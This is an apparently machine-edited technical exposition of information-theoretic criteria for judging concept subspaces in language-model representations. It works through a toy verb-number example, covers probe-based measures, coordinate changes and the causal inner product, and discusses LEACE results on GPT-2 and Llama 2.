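Guerner and colleagues add containment and stability to exclude subspaces whose removal damages the rest of the representation. Without them, a projection can do well on the other two criteria by deleting far more than the concept. They expect this especially when a concept is encoded non-linearly, since erasing it with a linear projection may require removing extra dimensions that hold other information.

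The differences in the encapsulation and stability criteria can't be negative, because each part is computed from the whole representation and so can't contain more information than the whole. A perfect subspace satisfies all four inequalities for every positive ε. Guerner and colleagues don't recommend a tolerance for real subspaces, and no single number would suit every concept. In the running example, 0.05 bits is a small share of the 0.88 bits for verb number, but it could be most of the information about a concept whose value is nearly always the same.

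### Scoring candidates on the verb example

We can work out all four scores for the verb example by hand. In the stricter version, the model writes only *goes* (70%) and *walk* (30%). In the milder version, it writes *goes* 60% of the time, *go* 5%, *walks* 10% and *walk* 25%. The table gives the left-hand side of each inequality in bits, where 0 is ideal. The last candidate in each version is the empty subspace, so nothing is erased.

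| Version | Candidate concept subspace | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | Number axis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stricter | Verb axis | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Stricter | Whole plane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stricter | Empty | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Milder | Number axis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Milder | Verb axis | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Milder | Whole plane | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
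| Milder | Empty | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for the two axes follow from the previous section, since recombination makes verb and number independent. If the number axis is the candidate, each part contains exactly what it should. If the verb axis is the candidate, the concept part contains none of the 0.88 bits of information about number and all of the information about the verb (0.88 bits in the stricter version and 0.93 in the milder one).

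When the candidate is the whole plane, the remaining part is always zero, so there is nothing to recombine and q is the same as the original distribution. The concept part is the entire representation, so it contains all the information about number and leaves none outside. The plane therefore passes erasure and encapsulation in both versions. But the concept part also contains I(X; H | C), the information about the next word beyond its number, which is the 0.61 bits calculated in the previous section for the milder version. The plane fails containment by this amount because the concept part has all of this information, and it fails stability by the same amount because the remaining part has none.

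In the stricter version, that quantity is zero, so the whole plane meets all four criteria. Only the dimension limit from the first section excludes it. That limit is one fewer than the number of concept values, so with two values, singular and plural, it is one dimension. If "n/a" counted as a third value, the limit would be two dimensions, and the plane would be allowed.

The limit doesn't single out the number axis either, because the criteria can't distinguish number from verb in a model that never uses them separately. In the stricter version, every representation lies on the diagonal through (−1, −1) and (1, 1). If that diagonal is the candidate, the remaining part is again always zero, and the diagonal passes all four criteria with only one dimension. Mean projection and LEACE would find this same line.

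They can in the milder version, where mean projection and LEACE both give the tilted line described earlier, 35 degrees from the number axis. Recombination then produces points that aren't at the corners of the square. If we assume the model writes the word at the nearest corner, the scores are 0.003 bits for erasure, 0.05 for encapsulation, 0.13 for containment and 0.22 for stability. The tilted line would look almost perfect if we measured only erasure. Stability shows the error most clearly, because removing the line destroys more than a third of the 0.61 bits about the verb that are separate from number.

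### When concept information adds up

One might expect the information in the two parts to add up to the information in the whole:

I_q(C; a, b) = I_q(C; a) + I_q(C; b)

Guerner and colleagues prove this for the case where erasure and encapsulation both hold and ε shrinks to zero. The difference between the two sides is

[ I_q(C; a, b) − I_q(C; a) ] − I_q(C; b)

The term in square brackets lies between 0 and ε by encapsulation, and I_q(C; b) lies in the same range by erasure. Their difference therefore lies between −ε and ε, and goes to zero as ε does.

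The result is modest, since one of the two terms in the sum also goes to zero. It doesn't imply that concept information can be divided between the parts of every representation. The standard counterexample is the exclusive-or of two coin flips, which has one value when the flips match and another when they differ. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, use it to illustrate synergy, which is information that several sources provide only together.

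For an example of this case using the four verb forms, suppose all four are equally common and each context determines the next word. The vertical coordinate, which encodes number, is the concept part, and the horizontal coordinate, which encodes the verb, is the remaining part. These are independent fair bits, so recombination changes nothing. Suppose also that a word list assigns one concept value to *walk* and *goes* and the other to *walks* and *go*. This is a strange concept, but the definitions allow it. Knowing only that the form is plural leaves *walk* and *go* equally likely, and they have different values. Knowing only the verb is equally uninformative, but knowing both the number and the verb determines the value.

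Erasure therefore passes with 0 bits, while encapsulation fails by 1 bit. The two parts contain 0 bits in total, but the whole contains 1. When Guerner and colleagues introduce encapsulation, they write as if it follows from erasure, so that projecting onto the concept subspace of a good eraser keeps nearly all of the concept information. The exclusive-or example shows that encapsulation does not follow from erasure in general. This does not affect their proof of the sum, because the proof assumes both criteria.

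The implication does hold when each concept value has only one word, such as *walk* for plural and *walks* for singular. The difference between the two words' scores is then a contribution from a plus a contribution from b, so a larger contribution from b favours the plural whatever a is. The remaining part can therefore carry zero information about number only if its contribution never varies, in which case the concept part carries all the information. An exclusive-or needs several words per value. Real word lists have several, but a list of matched singular and plural forms is far less likely to produce an exclusive-or than the artificial list above.

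### How the criteria depend on each other

An exact formula shows how far the sum can fall short. The chain rule for mutual information says that the information b carries about C and a together is the information about either one, plus whatever b adds about the other once the first is known:

I_q(b; a) + I_q(b; C | a) = I_q(b; C) + I_q(b; a | C)

Recombination makes the parts independent, so the first term is zero. The second term is the encapsulation gap, I_q(C; a, b) − I_q(C; a). This gives

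encapsulation gap = I_q(C; b) + I_q(a; b | C)

The last term measures how much one part reveals about the other once the concept value is known. Two fair coin flips are independent, but if you know whether they match, you can infer one from the other. In the exclusive-or example, this term is 1 bit, which is the amount missing from the sum.

Since the last term can't be negative, the parts can't add up to more than the whole under q. In real text, their sum can exceed the whole because both parts may carry the same information. In the stricter verb example, with the representations as they occur, each axis has 0.88 bits about number and the whole plane also has 0.88, so the sum is twice the total. The whole minus the sum of the parts is called interaction information. Williams and Beer show that it equals synergy minus redundancy (information available from either source) and therefore confounds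 the two. In one of their examples, it is zero because half a bit of synergy cancels half a bit of redundancy.

A correct sum is therefore weak evidence that a candidate is good. The verb axis is the simplest example. It contains 0 bits about number and its complement contains 0.88, so the sum is correct even though the candidate is entirely wrong.

The formula has another consequence, which Guerner and colleagues do not draw: the encapsulation gap is at least as large as I_q(C; b), so a subspace that passes encapsulation also passes erasure at the same tolerance. A similar argument links the other two criteria. Applying the chain rule to a, b and X, with C known throughout, gives

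I_q(X; a | C) = stability gap + I_q(a; b | C) − I_q(a; b | X, C)

where the stability gap is the left-hand side of the stability criterion. The second term on the right is at most the encapsulation gap, and the third can only lower the total. The information that containment limits is therefore no larger than the stability and encapsulation gaps combined. A subspace that passes encapsulation and stability at tolerance ε passes erasure at ε and containment at 2ε.

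In principle, then, two criteria are enough. Erasure and containment still help locate a fault, because each measures a single part, but they can't replace the other two. Suppose the concept part contains the number and one extra fair bit, the remaining part contains another fair bit, and the verb is *go* when the two bits match and *walk* when they differ. Neither part alone reveals the verb, so containment passes. But stability fails by 1 bit because the remaining part no longer determines the verb.

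Erasure and stability are the most important pair in practice, because researchers who remove a concept usually check that the concept is gone and that the other information has survived. The exclusive-or example passes both. Given the concept value, the remaining part still identifies the word, so stability passes with 0 bits. For example, if the value is the one shared by *walk* and *goes*, the verb is enough to tell them apart. Containment fails by 1 bit because the concept part also identifies the word once the concept value is given, and encapsulation fails by 1 bit as before. Passing both criteria for the complement therefore does not establish that the removed subspace held the concept.

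### Probe-based counterparts

Naowarat and colleagues propose four measures that closely resemble the four criteria but use the accuracy of linear probes. Two of the measures require labels for a second concept, such as profession when the first concept is gender.

| Criterion | Probe-based measure | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Leakage: accuracy on the concept outside the subspace | Accuracy of always guessing the most common value |
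| Encapsulation | Retention: accuracy on the concept inside the subspace | Accuracy on the full representation |
| Containment | Purity: error rate on the second concept inside the subspace | Error rate of always guessing its most common value |
| Stability | Interference: error rate on the second concept outside the subspace | Error rate on the full representation |

The names can be confusing because Naowarat and colleagues use "containment" for leakage and retention together, which correspond to erasure and encapsulation. They note that work on concept erasure usually reports leakage and interference but not retention or purity. Leakage and interference are the two tests that the exclusive-or passes.

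Their results for BERT show that purity and interference depend on which concept one starts from. A subspace for gender had almost no effect on profession. But a probe could partly predict gender from inside the subspaces for the 28 professions, and removing the profession subspace found by LEACE made gender harder to predict from what was left. The overlap was visible only in the larger subspace, and a one-dimensional subspace can look well separated from a concept with 28 values simply because one dimension can hold so little information.

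The subspace's size also creates a trade-off between the criteria. For speaker identity in the speech model HuBERT, enlarging the subspace from 40 to 700 dimensions steadily improved retention and reduced leakage, and interference stayed low up to 500 dimensions. But purity fell as the subspace took in more information about speech sounds. Similarly, the whole plane in the verb example contains all the information about number, but also everything else the plane represents.

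Containment and stability cover everything that affects the next word, so they don't require choosing a second concept. This is an advantage over purity and interference, which can miss damage to unlabelled features. However, containment and stability cover only the next word, so a candidate can delete any information that affects only later words without losing stability. Holstege and colleagues' SPLICE method builds a narrower form of stability into the fitting, for one labelled feature.

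In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) score interventions on completeness, how fully they remove or change the target property, and selectivity, how little they change other properties. The researchers tested BERT on sentences such as *the boy with the keys locks the door*, with the grammatical number of *boy* as the target and that of *keys* as the property to leave alone. They measured the effect on each property with separate probes, which they trained on a subsample where the two properties were independent, to keep the probes from using one noun's number to predict the other's. This subsampling serves a similar purpose to recombining representations, but it requires knowing and labelling the correlated property.

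An intervention that does nothing has a perfect selectivity of 1, and its completeness is 0 if the probe was already certain of the target property. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 0.5, so Canby and colleagues use the harmonic mean, 2cs/(c + s) for completeness c and selectivity s, which is 0. Similarly, the empty subspace in the table above has perfect containment and stability but no erasure. Averaging the four criteria would inflate its score, which is a good reason to report them separately.

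### The criteria as ratios

A gap of 0.1 bits is hard to interpret without knowing how much information there was. Guerner and colleagues therefore convert the criteria into ratios, on which higher is better and 1 is meant to be ideal:

- Erasure ratio: 1 − I_q(C; b) / I(C; H)
- Encapsulation ratio: I_q(C; a) / I(C; H)
- Containment ratio: 1 − I_q(X; a | C) / I(X; H | C)
- Stability ratio: I_q(X; b | C) / I(X; H | C)

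There are two more ratios. The correlational erasure ratio replaces I_q(C; b) with the information about the concept that the remaining part carries in the original distribution, so comparing it with the erasure ratio shows how much difference recombination makes. The reconstructed ratio, [I_q(C; a) + I_q(C; b)] / I(C; H), checks whether the concept information in the two parts adds up to the total. The verb axis has a perfect reconstructed ratio of 1, and its erasure and encapsulation ratios are 0.

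Guerner and colleagues expect the ratios to fall between 0 and 1, but the formulas don't guarantee it. The information in each part is measured under the counterfactual distribution, while the denominator is measured under the original one. A part can't contain more information than the whole under the same distribution, but it can here if recombining the parts increases the total information.

The milder verb example shows this for the correct subspace. As the previous section showed, recombination raises the information about the word, beyond its number, from 0.61 to 0.93 bits, and the verb axis keeps all of it. The stability ratio is 0.93/0.61 = 1.53 when the number axis is the candidate, and the containment ratio is 1 − 1.53 = −0.53 when the verb axis is the candidate. In the stricter version, the denominator is zero, so neither ratio is defined.

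The encapsulation ratio can also exceed 1. Suppose the score of the plural form minus that of the singular is the sum of a contribution from each part. In half of the contexts, the concept part contributes 2 and the remaining part −1, and in the other half they contribute −2 and 1. The difference is always 1 or −1, so the favoured form has a probability of 73% and I(C; H) is 0.16 bits. When the parts are paired independently, their contributions have opposite signs only half the time. The concept part then carries 0.37 bits about number, and the encapsulation ratio is 2.3. This candidate is still slightly imperfect by the original definition, because the whole recombined representation carries 0.44 bits, 0.07 more than the concept part.

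A stability ratio above 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean there is an error in the calculation, and some of the ratios that Guerner and colleagues measured are slightly above 1. An imperfect subspace can also have a ratio of exactly 1. In the milder example, a remaining part that kept only 0.61 of the 0.93 recombined bits would have a ratio of 1 despite having lost about a third of the information.

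Dividing by the total under q instead would keep the encapsulation and stability ratios between 0 and 1, and only a candidate that lost nothing would reach 1. But q depends on the candidate, so each candidate would have a different denominator. The original distribution gives them all the same denominator, which makes it easier to compare how many bits they keep. Reporting I_q(C; a, b) and I_q(X; a, b | C) next to the ratios would let readers check both.

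## Whether the model's word distribution fixes the subspace

The four criteria use the model's word probabilities and the coordinates of its representations, but the probabilities don't fully determine the coordinates. Let E be the output matrix, so that Eh lists the scores of all words. For any invertible matrix A,

(EA⁻¹)(Ah) = Eh

If a model computes Ah instead of h and uses the output matrix EA⁻¹ instead of E, it gives every word the same probability as the original model does after every text, so the two can't be told apart by their inputs and outputs. But A may not preserve right angles, and Guerner and colleagues define the remaining part of h as the part perpendicular to the concept subspace.

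### The verb example in sheared coordinates

Guerner and colleagues don't discuss changes of coordinates, but we can work out the effect on the verb example by hand. Write a representation as (l, n), where l encodes the verb and n its number. Let A be the shear with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which maps (l, n) to (l + n, n). An output vector (x, y) then becomes (x, y − x). The representation of *The kids* moves from (1, 2) to (3, 2), and the scores stay the same:

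| Next word | Old output vector | New output vector | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| walks | (1, −1) | (1, −2) | −1 |
| go | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| goes | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | −3 |

The shear leaves the verb axis horizontal but turns the number axis into the line through (1, 1). The orthogonal complement of that line is the line through (1, −1), not the verb axis, which now meets the number line at 45 degrees. Splitting a sheared representation orthogonally gives

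(l + n, n) = (n + l/2)(1, 1) + (l/2)(1, −1)

The first term is the concept part and the second is the remaining part. Now keep this remaining part and take the concept part from another text, with coordinates l′ and n′. Undoing the shear shows which verb and number the model will predict from the sum:

verb = l, number = n′ + (l′ − l)/2

The predicted number now depends on l, which comes from the remaining part. If the remaining part comes from a *go* context (l = −1) and the concept part from a *walk* context (l′ = 1), the number coordinate rises by 1, towards the plural. If the two contexts are swapped, it falls by 1. Erasure therefore fails, even though the model still computes the same function.

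To measure the failure, suppose the four corners (±1, ±1) are equally common and the model uses the softmax from the first section. The representations then contain 0.47 bits of information about number. The table gives the four criteria in bits, where 0 is ideal.

| Coordinates | Candidate concept subspace | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Number axis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
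| Sheared | Line through (1, 1) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Sheared | Vertical axis | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The vertical axis passes the first two criteria because the second coordinate still determines the odds of plural against singular. But swapping that coordinate between texts changes the verb to l + n − n′, so the axis fails the other two criteria.

The leak through the line (1, 1) is small here, but its size depends on A. If A also stretches the verb axis by a factor of 4, the number becomes n′ + 2(l′ − l) and the erasure score rises to 0.19 bits.

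An oblique projection restores the original result. Let P be the projection onto the verb axis in the original coordinates. In the sheared coordinates, the matching map is

P′ = APA⁻¹, which sends (x, y) to (x − y, 0)

It removes the line through (1, 1), as before, but its output lies on the verb axis. For (l + n, n), the remaining part is (l, 0) and the concept part is (n, n). Recombining parts from two texts gives (l + n′, n′), which represents verb l and number n′, and all four scores return to zero. The same formula works for any A and P, because each part in the new coordinates is A times the old part. LEACE's oblique map makes this adjustment automatically, because it computes its complement from covariances in the data.

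A change of coordinates therefore preserves a pair of subspaces, one for the concept and one for everything else, but not necessarily the right angle between them. If an orthogonal pair meets the criteria, every equivalent model also has a pair that meets them, but that pair may be oblique. A poor score for an orthogonal pair may mean that no good pair exists, or that the good pair isn't perpendicular in these coordinates.

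### Probe vectors and representation vectors

The two imperfect candidates in the sheared model are the line along which number shifts the representation and the line that a probe for number reads. In Garg and colleagues' terms, number now has the representation vector (1, 1) and the probe vector (0, 1), while the verb has (1, 0) and (1, −1). These vectors match their example from the first section, with the verb replacing "cat" and number replacing "happy". In the original coordinates, each feature's two vectors are the same.

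For linear probes to work, each probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. This condition doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. If a change of coordinates turns each representation vector v into Av, it turns each probe vector w into (A⁻¹)ᵀw, and the product w · v stays the same. The condition doesn't directly limit the angles among the representation vectors.

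Garg and colleagues prove that these angles can be far from right angles. They take many nearly perpendicular unit vectors, reserve two of them, p and q, and assign one of the rest, cᵢ, to each feature i. In one version of their construction, feature i has the representation vector cᵢ + 3p and the probe vector cᵢ + 3q. The representation vectors of any two features then point almost the same way, with a cosine of about 0.9, and so do their probe vectors. But a feature's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only about 0.1. Linear probes can still read all the features accurately, provided that few are active at once and there are enough neurons. The number of neurons required grows with the number of features at the same rate as in the ordinary arrangement.

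Such arrangements need long vectors. Garg and colleagues show that if no vector is longer than γ and the probes' error is below ε, the cosine between a feature's two vectors is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = 1 and a negligible error, the two vectors coincide and different features are perpendicular. This may be a reason to expect right angles in trained models, because weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, discourages long output vectors. But the proof doesn't show that training keeps both sets of vectors short enough.

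### Which changes a real network permits

Yao and colleagues sort claims about representations by which coordinate changes leave them true. Every row of the table allows shifts of the origin.

| Allowed changes | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | The dimension of a subspace, whether one subspace contains another, the dimension of their intersection |
| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | Also cosines, right angles and the leading principal components |
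| Rotations and reflections only | Also lengths, distances and the size of an intervention |

If one can change a model's parameters so that the network computes the same function but a claim about the model becomes false, the claim is about those parameters, not the function. The claim that grammatical number occupies one dimension remains true under any invertible linear map of the representation space. The claim that its complement is perpendicular to it depends on a measure of angle, which such a map can change. Methods for finding a subspace also differ in whether they depend on such a measure. Taking the difference of two class means requires no measure of angle or length, but principal component analysis does, because it ranks directions by their variance.

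Which changes to a representation leave the model's output the same depends on where in the network one reads it. Yao and colleagues concentrate on attention, which transfers information between words. Attention compares a query vector from one word with a key vector from another by taking their dot product. Applying any invertible matrix to the keys and its inverse transpose to the queries preserves these products but can change the cosine between two keys, so the function the model computes doesn't determine that cosine. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, usually limits the allowed changes to rotating and scaling pairs of coordinates separately, but these changes can still alter the cosine.

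KeyDiff, a 2025 method for saving memory, chooses which stored keys to discard by their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues point out that two sets of parameters for the same function could lead it to discard different keys. They dispute that these cosines explain the computation, but not that the method works.

Changes to queries and keys don't affect the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Researchers usually take h from this stream in the middle layers. Most current models normalize the stream before each layer reads it, dividing the vector by its size and multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor, the gain. If we merge the gains into the weight matrices that follow, rotate everything the layers write to the stream, and undo the rotation wherever they read from it, the network still computes the same function, because a rotation doesn't change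 a vector's size. A shear changes the sizes of different vectors by different factors, so undoing it after normalization wouldn't restore the original values. The changes to the residual stream that keep the function the same therefore preserve right angles, so an orthogonal complement is a reasonable choice there.

The final layer allows more freedom. We can apply Yao and colleagues' test to the output matrix, though they do not analyse it themselves. Doubling a coordinate's gain in the last normalization and halving the matching column of the output matrix changes no scores. One can stretch each coordinate independently this way, which can change right angles. For example, doubling the first coordinate turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which meet at 53 degrees. The shear in the verb example would need an extra matrix after the normalization, which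 standard architectures don't have. Models such as GPT-2, which use one matrix for both input and output, have less freedom because halving a column would also change the input vectors.

Splitting the representation before the last normalization would avoid the final gains. But the concept part and the remaining part would then no longer contribute separately and additively to the word scores, because normalization divides by the representation's overall size, which depends on both parts.

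Training produces one particular network with fixed coordinates, and Yao and colleagues accept that one may study its geometry. But if a geometric property changes when the parameters are altered without changing the network's function, it belongs to the parameters and the training procedure that produced them. To make a more general claim, researchers would need to show that the property is stable across training runs with different random starting points, which Yao and colleagues say is rarely done. This matters less to someone who only wants to edit one existing model.

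### Choosing the angles from the output vectors

Another response is to measure angles in a way that adapts to the coordinates, as Park and colleagues do with the causal inner product. They start from pairs of words that differ in a concept W, such as *king* and *queen*, and take the direction g_W of the difference between their output vectors. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) restates the definition to require that the differences for all such pairs point in exactly the same direction, though their lengths may vary. The product g_W · h then determines the odds of *queen* against *king*, so g_W acts as a probe vector. The aim is to find the matching representation vector, s_W, which changes these odds without affecting other concepts.

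Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as a word's gender and its language can. A causal inner product is a rule ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy, with a suitable matrix M, that makes g_W and g_Z perpendicular whenever W and Z are causally separable. Park and colleagues prove that M then converts probe vectors into representation vectors:

1. The vector s_W must not change the odds for a separable concept Z, so g_Z · s_W = 0.
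2. The vector Mg_W has this property, because g_ZᵀMg_W = 0.
3. If d − 1 such concepts have directions that span the space together with g_W, only one line has this property, so s_W must be a multiple of Mg_W.

The definition doesn't specify which M to use. Park and colleagues' explicit choice is M = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with each vocabulary word counted once. This is correct if separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. The product s_W · e(w) measures how strongly a word w expresses W. If these products are uncorrelated for W and Z, then s_ZᵀΣs_W = 0, so Σs_W is perpendicular to every s_Z. Because g_W is also perpendicular to every s_Z, Σs_W and g_W must be parallel, and s_W is a multiple of Σ⁻¹g_W. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent procedure, which multiplies the output vectors by Σ^(−1/2) and then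 uses ordinary angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly moves words and contexts into shared coordinates where the ordinary dot product gives the scores.

The corresponding test for whether two shifts s and t in representation space are perpendicular is sᵀΣt = 0, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. In the verb example, Σ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) after the shear. This makes (1, 1) and (1, 0) perpendicular, so the complement of the number line is again the verb axis. The result doesn't depend on A, because Σ changes along with the output vectors.

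The angle Σ gives between two concept axes depends on the vocabulary. If *goes* were missing, the number and verb axes would be at 120 degrees under Σ, even though the two coordinates would work as before for the other three words. A real vocabulary contains many rare words and word fragments, and this method gives each of them as much weight as *the*.

Park and colleagues reported that many separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product in Llama 2 7B. The main objection to this evidence comes from Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Two random vectors in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 in Llama 2 7B's 4,096 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues also found that whitening (multiplying by Σ^(−1/2))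 makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. Lee and colleagues agree that this weakens the empirical claim, and add that Park and colleagues' theory applies only to the last layer.

*When Language Representations Interact* still uses near-zero cosines as evidence of separability, and the objection undermines that evidence. Any study that uses cosines this way needs a comparison with random directions. But the objection doesn't affect how the inner product adapts to a change of coordinates. A better test of the choice of Σ would be to add Σ⁻¹g_W to a representation and check whether W changes while other concepts stay the same.

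### What equal predictions do determine

The equation at the start of this section shows that two models related by an invertible matrix make the same predictions. Under certain conditions the converse also holds. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved for a large family of models that the function a model computes determines its representations up to a linear map. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) states the result for next-word predictors. If two models have representations of the same dimension d and give the same probabilities after every text, an invertible matrix relates their representations, provided that one of the models satisfies a diversity condition. Its representations and the differences between its output vectors must both span all d dimensions.

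The proof uses the log-odds of two words:

log [ p(w | text) / p(v | text) ] = (e(w) − e(v)) · h

Let D be a matrix with d linearly independent rows, each equal to the vector of a different word minus the vector of a fixed word v. The entries of Dh are the log-odds of these d words relative to v. The second model has the same log-odds, so Dh = D̃h̃, where D̃ and h̃ are its corresponding matrix and representation. Therefore h = D⁻¹D̃h̃, with the same matrix D⁻¹D̃ for every text.

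Marconato and colleagues prove that, without the diversity condition, if two models make the same predictions, a linear map still relates the parts of their representations that contribute to the scores, even if the models have different dimensions. The rest can differ arbitrarily. If a model records the plural along a line perpendicular to every output vector, as in the first section's example, an equivalent model could bend that line into a curve or leave it out.

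Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties all equivalent models share, such as parallel differences between output vectors. When all dimensions contribute to the scores, the difference between the vectors of *easy* and *easiest* is parallel to that between *lucky* and *luckiest* if and only if the two pairs' log-odds are proportional across all contexts. This condition depends only on probabilities, so it holds in either all equivalent models or none. In the verb example, the log-odds of *walk* against *walks* always equal those of *go* against *goes*, so both pairs share one direction for grammatical number in every equivalent model.

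They prove a similar result for probes. Suppose that adding the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text changes its representation by a fixed linear rule, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. A linear probe on the representation of the original text can then predict the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". Under suitable conditions, either all equivalent models have this property or none do. The shear example shows that perpendicularity can't be shared in this way.

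The theorems apply only to the last layer of models that make exactly the same predictions. Marconato and colleagues warn that separately trained models may not predict identically, because their limited dimension may prevent them from matching the distribution of real text. Softmax also prevents an exact match, because it gives some probability even to sequences that never occur in real text. Their proof requires the two models to have the same vocabulary. It therefore doesn't establish that any two good language models have linearly related representations.

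Even one model's exact word distribution may not provide a perfect concept subspace, whether orthogonal or oblique. A shift that changed only grammatical number would have to preserve the odds between any two singular verbs and between any two plural verbs. It would therefore have to be perpendicular to the difference between the output vectors in each of these pairs. In the toy vocabulary, *walks* and *goes* impose the same condition as *walk* and *go*, which leaves one line of possible shifts. In a real vocabulary, with thousands of verbs, these differences may span all d dimensions, and then only a shift of zero meets every condition exactly. Any useful subspace in such a model is an approximation, and choosing one requires deciding which errors matter most. The four criteria do this by weighting errors by the model's probabilities. For an oblique pair that changes along with the coordinates,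 that weighting is the same in every equivalent model.

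## Applying the criteria to real models

Guerner and colleagues tested their criteria on six concepts: whether an English verb is singular or plural, whether a French adjective is masculine or feminine, and whether a restaurant review is positive or negative about each of ambiance, food, noise and service. They used GPT-2 large (2019) and Llama 2 7B (2023) for the English concepts, and a small French version of GPT-2 for gender. These models are now old, and nobody seems to have published an application of the four criteria to a newer one.

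### The procedure

1. Collect labelled texts. For verb number, the researchers took Wikipedia sentences from a 2016 collection, each with a singular or plural verb to predict. For French gender, they searched three collections of grammatically annotated sentences for nouns with an adjective. The reviews came from CEBaB, whose labels give the reviewer's opinion on each aspect. To make the model express that opinion in its next word, they added a phrase such as *The food was* to the end of each review, picked at random from five per concept. Without these phrases, erasure worked poorly.
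2. Fit the subspace. They ran LEACE on the last-layer representations of these texts and their labels. Each concept has two values, so the concept subspace is a line.
3. Make the word lists. Tagging software found third-person present verbs and French adjectives in Wikipedia, which the researchers matched into pairs such as *walks* and *walk*. For the reviews, they had ChatGPT write equally long lists of positive and negative adjectives.
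4. Generate text. Starting from nothing, the model writes until it ends the text or reaches its maximum length. At every position, they saved the next word, its concept value and the representation. They sampled both from the model's full distribution and from its most likely words only.
5. Split and recombine. They drew saved representations at random, split them with P, and averaged the model's predictions over independently drawn parts.
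6. Repeat. Three random splits of the labelled texts into training and test sets gave three versions of P, and they ran the evaluation three times for each.

At most positions in a text, the next word has no concept value, so erasure is trivial there. The researchers therefore fitted and tested P only on contexts where the next word has a value, and left "n/a" out of the concept information. For the containment and stability ratios, they added 3,000 randomly chosen words without a concept value in each run, so these ratios cover more than the listed verbs or adjectives, but not the whole vocabulary.

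Some words consist of several tokens, which the model predicts one at a time. Guerner and colleagues altered the representation only for the first token and left intact the new ones that the model computed for later tokens. They calculated a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens and the probability that the word ends after the last one. Without that last factor, the probability of *walk* would include texts that continue with *walking*.

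This rule causes trouble when both forms of a verb start with the same token. Suppose a tokenizer splits *accompany* and *accompanies* after *accompan*. Erasing number from the representation can change the probability of *accompan*, but the model still chooses the ending using a representation that encodes number, so erasure looks less effective than it was. The size of this effect depends on how many listed verbs split this way, which the researchers don't report.

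Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to settle three details. First, the criteria assume an orthogonal projection, but LEACE's usual map is oblique, and the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers converted it. Converting it would change both parts of the representation and therefore every score. Second, the paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm for the measured values. The value of 0.88 in its toy example is in bits, but if the software used natural logarithms, the 0.50 reported for number in GPT-2 large would be 0.72 bits. The base doesn't affect the ratios. Third, sampling uniformly from all saved positions gives long texts more weight than the formal definition does, which weights a text only by its probability.

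### How LEACE's line scored

The table gives the ratios from the previous sections, for which 1 is meant to be ideal. It omits Llama 2 on service.

| Concept | Model | Erasure | Correlational erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verb number | Llama 2 7B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
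| French gender | French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Ambiance | GPT-2 large | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Ambiance | Llama 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Food | GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Food | Llama 2 7B | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Noise | GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Noise | Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
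| Service | GPT-2 large | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Across all combinations, including the omitted one, erasure averaged 0.64, encapsulation 0.50, containment 0.77 and stability 0.83. The standard deviation of these ratios between runs was at most 0.05 for the two grammatical concepts and up to 0.14 for the reviews.

Guerner and colleagues conclude that LEACE can divide the space adequately but not perfectly. Their table doesn't include a random line for comparison. In a space with over a thousand dimensions, we would expect such a line to score close to 0 on erasure and encapsulation and close to 1 on containment and stability, because it would contain almost nothing of interest. High containment and stability are therefore weak evidence on their own, and the evidence that LEACE found something about verb number comes from erasure and encapsulation.

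### Where the rest of the concept information went

For verb number in GPT-2 large, the concept part has 52% as much information about number as the original representation, and the remaining part has 22%. That leaves 26% that neither part has. An exact formula, which follows from the one for the encapsulation gap in the section on the four criteria, divides this shortfall into two terms:

I(C; H) − I_q(C; a) − I_q(C; b) = [ I(C; H) − I_q(C; a, b) ] + I_q(a; b | C)

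The bracketed term is the information lost because recombined representations make the model less certain than real ones do. The last term is information that the two parts provide only together. The researchers report neither term separately.

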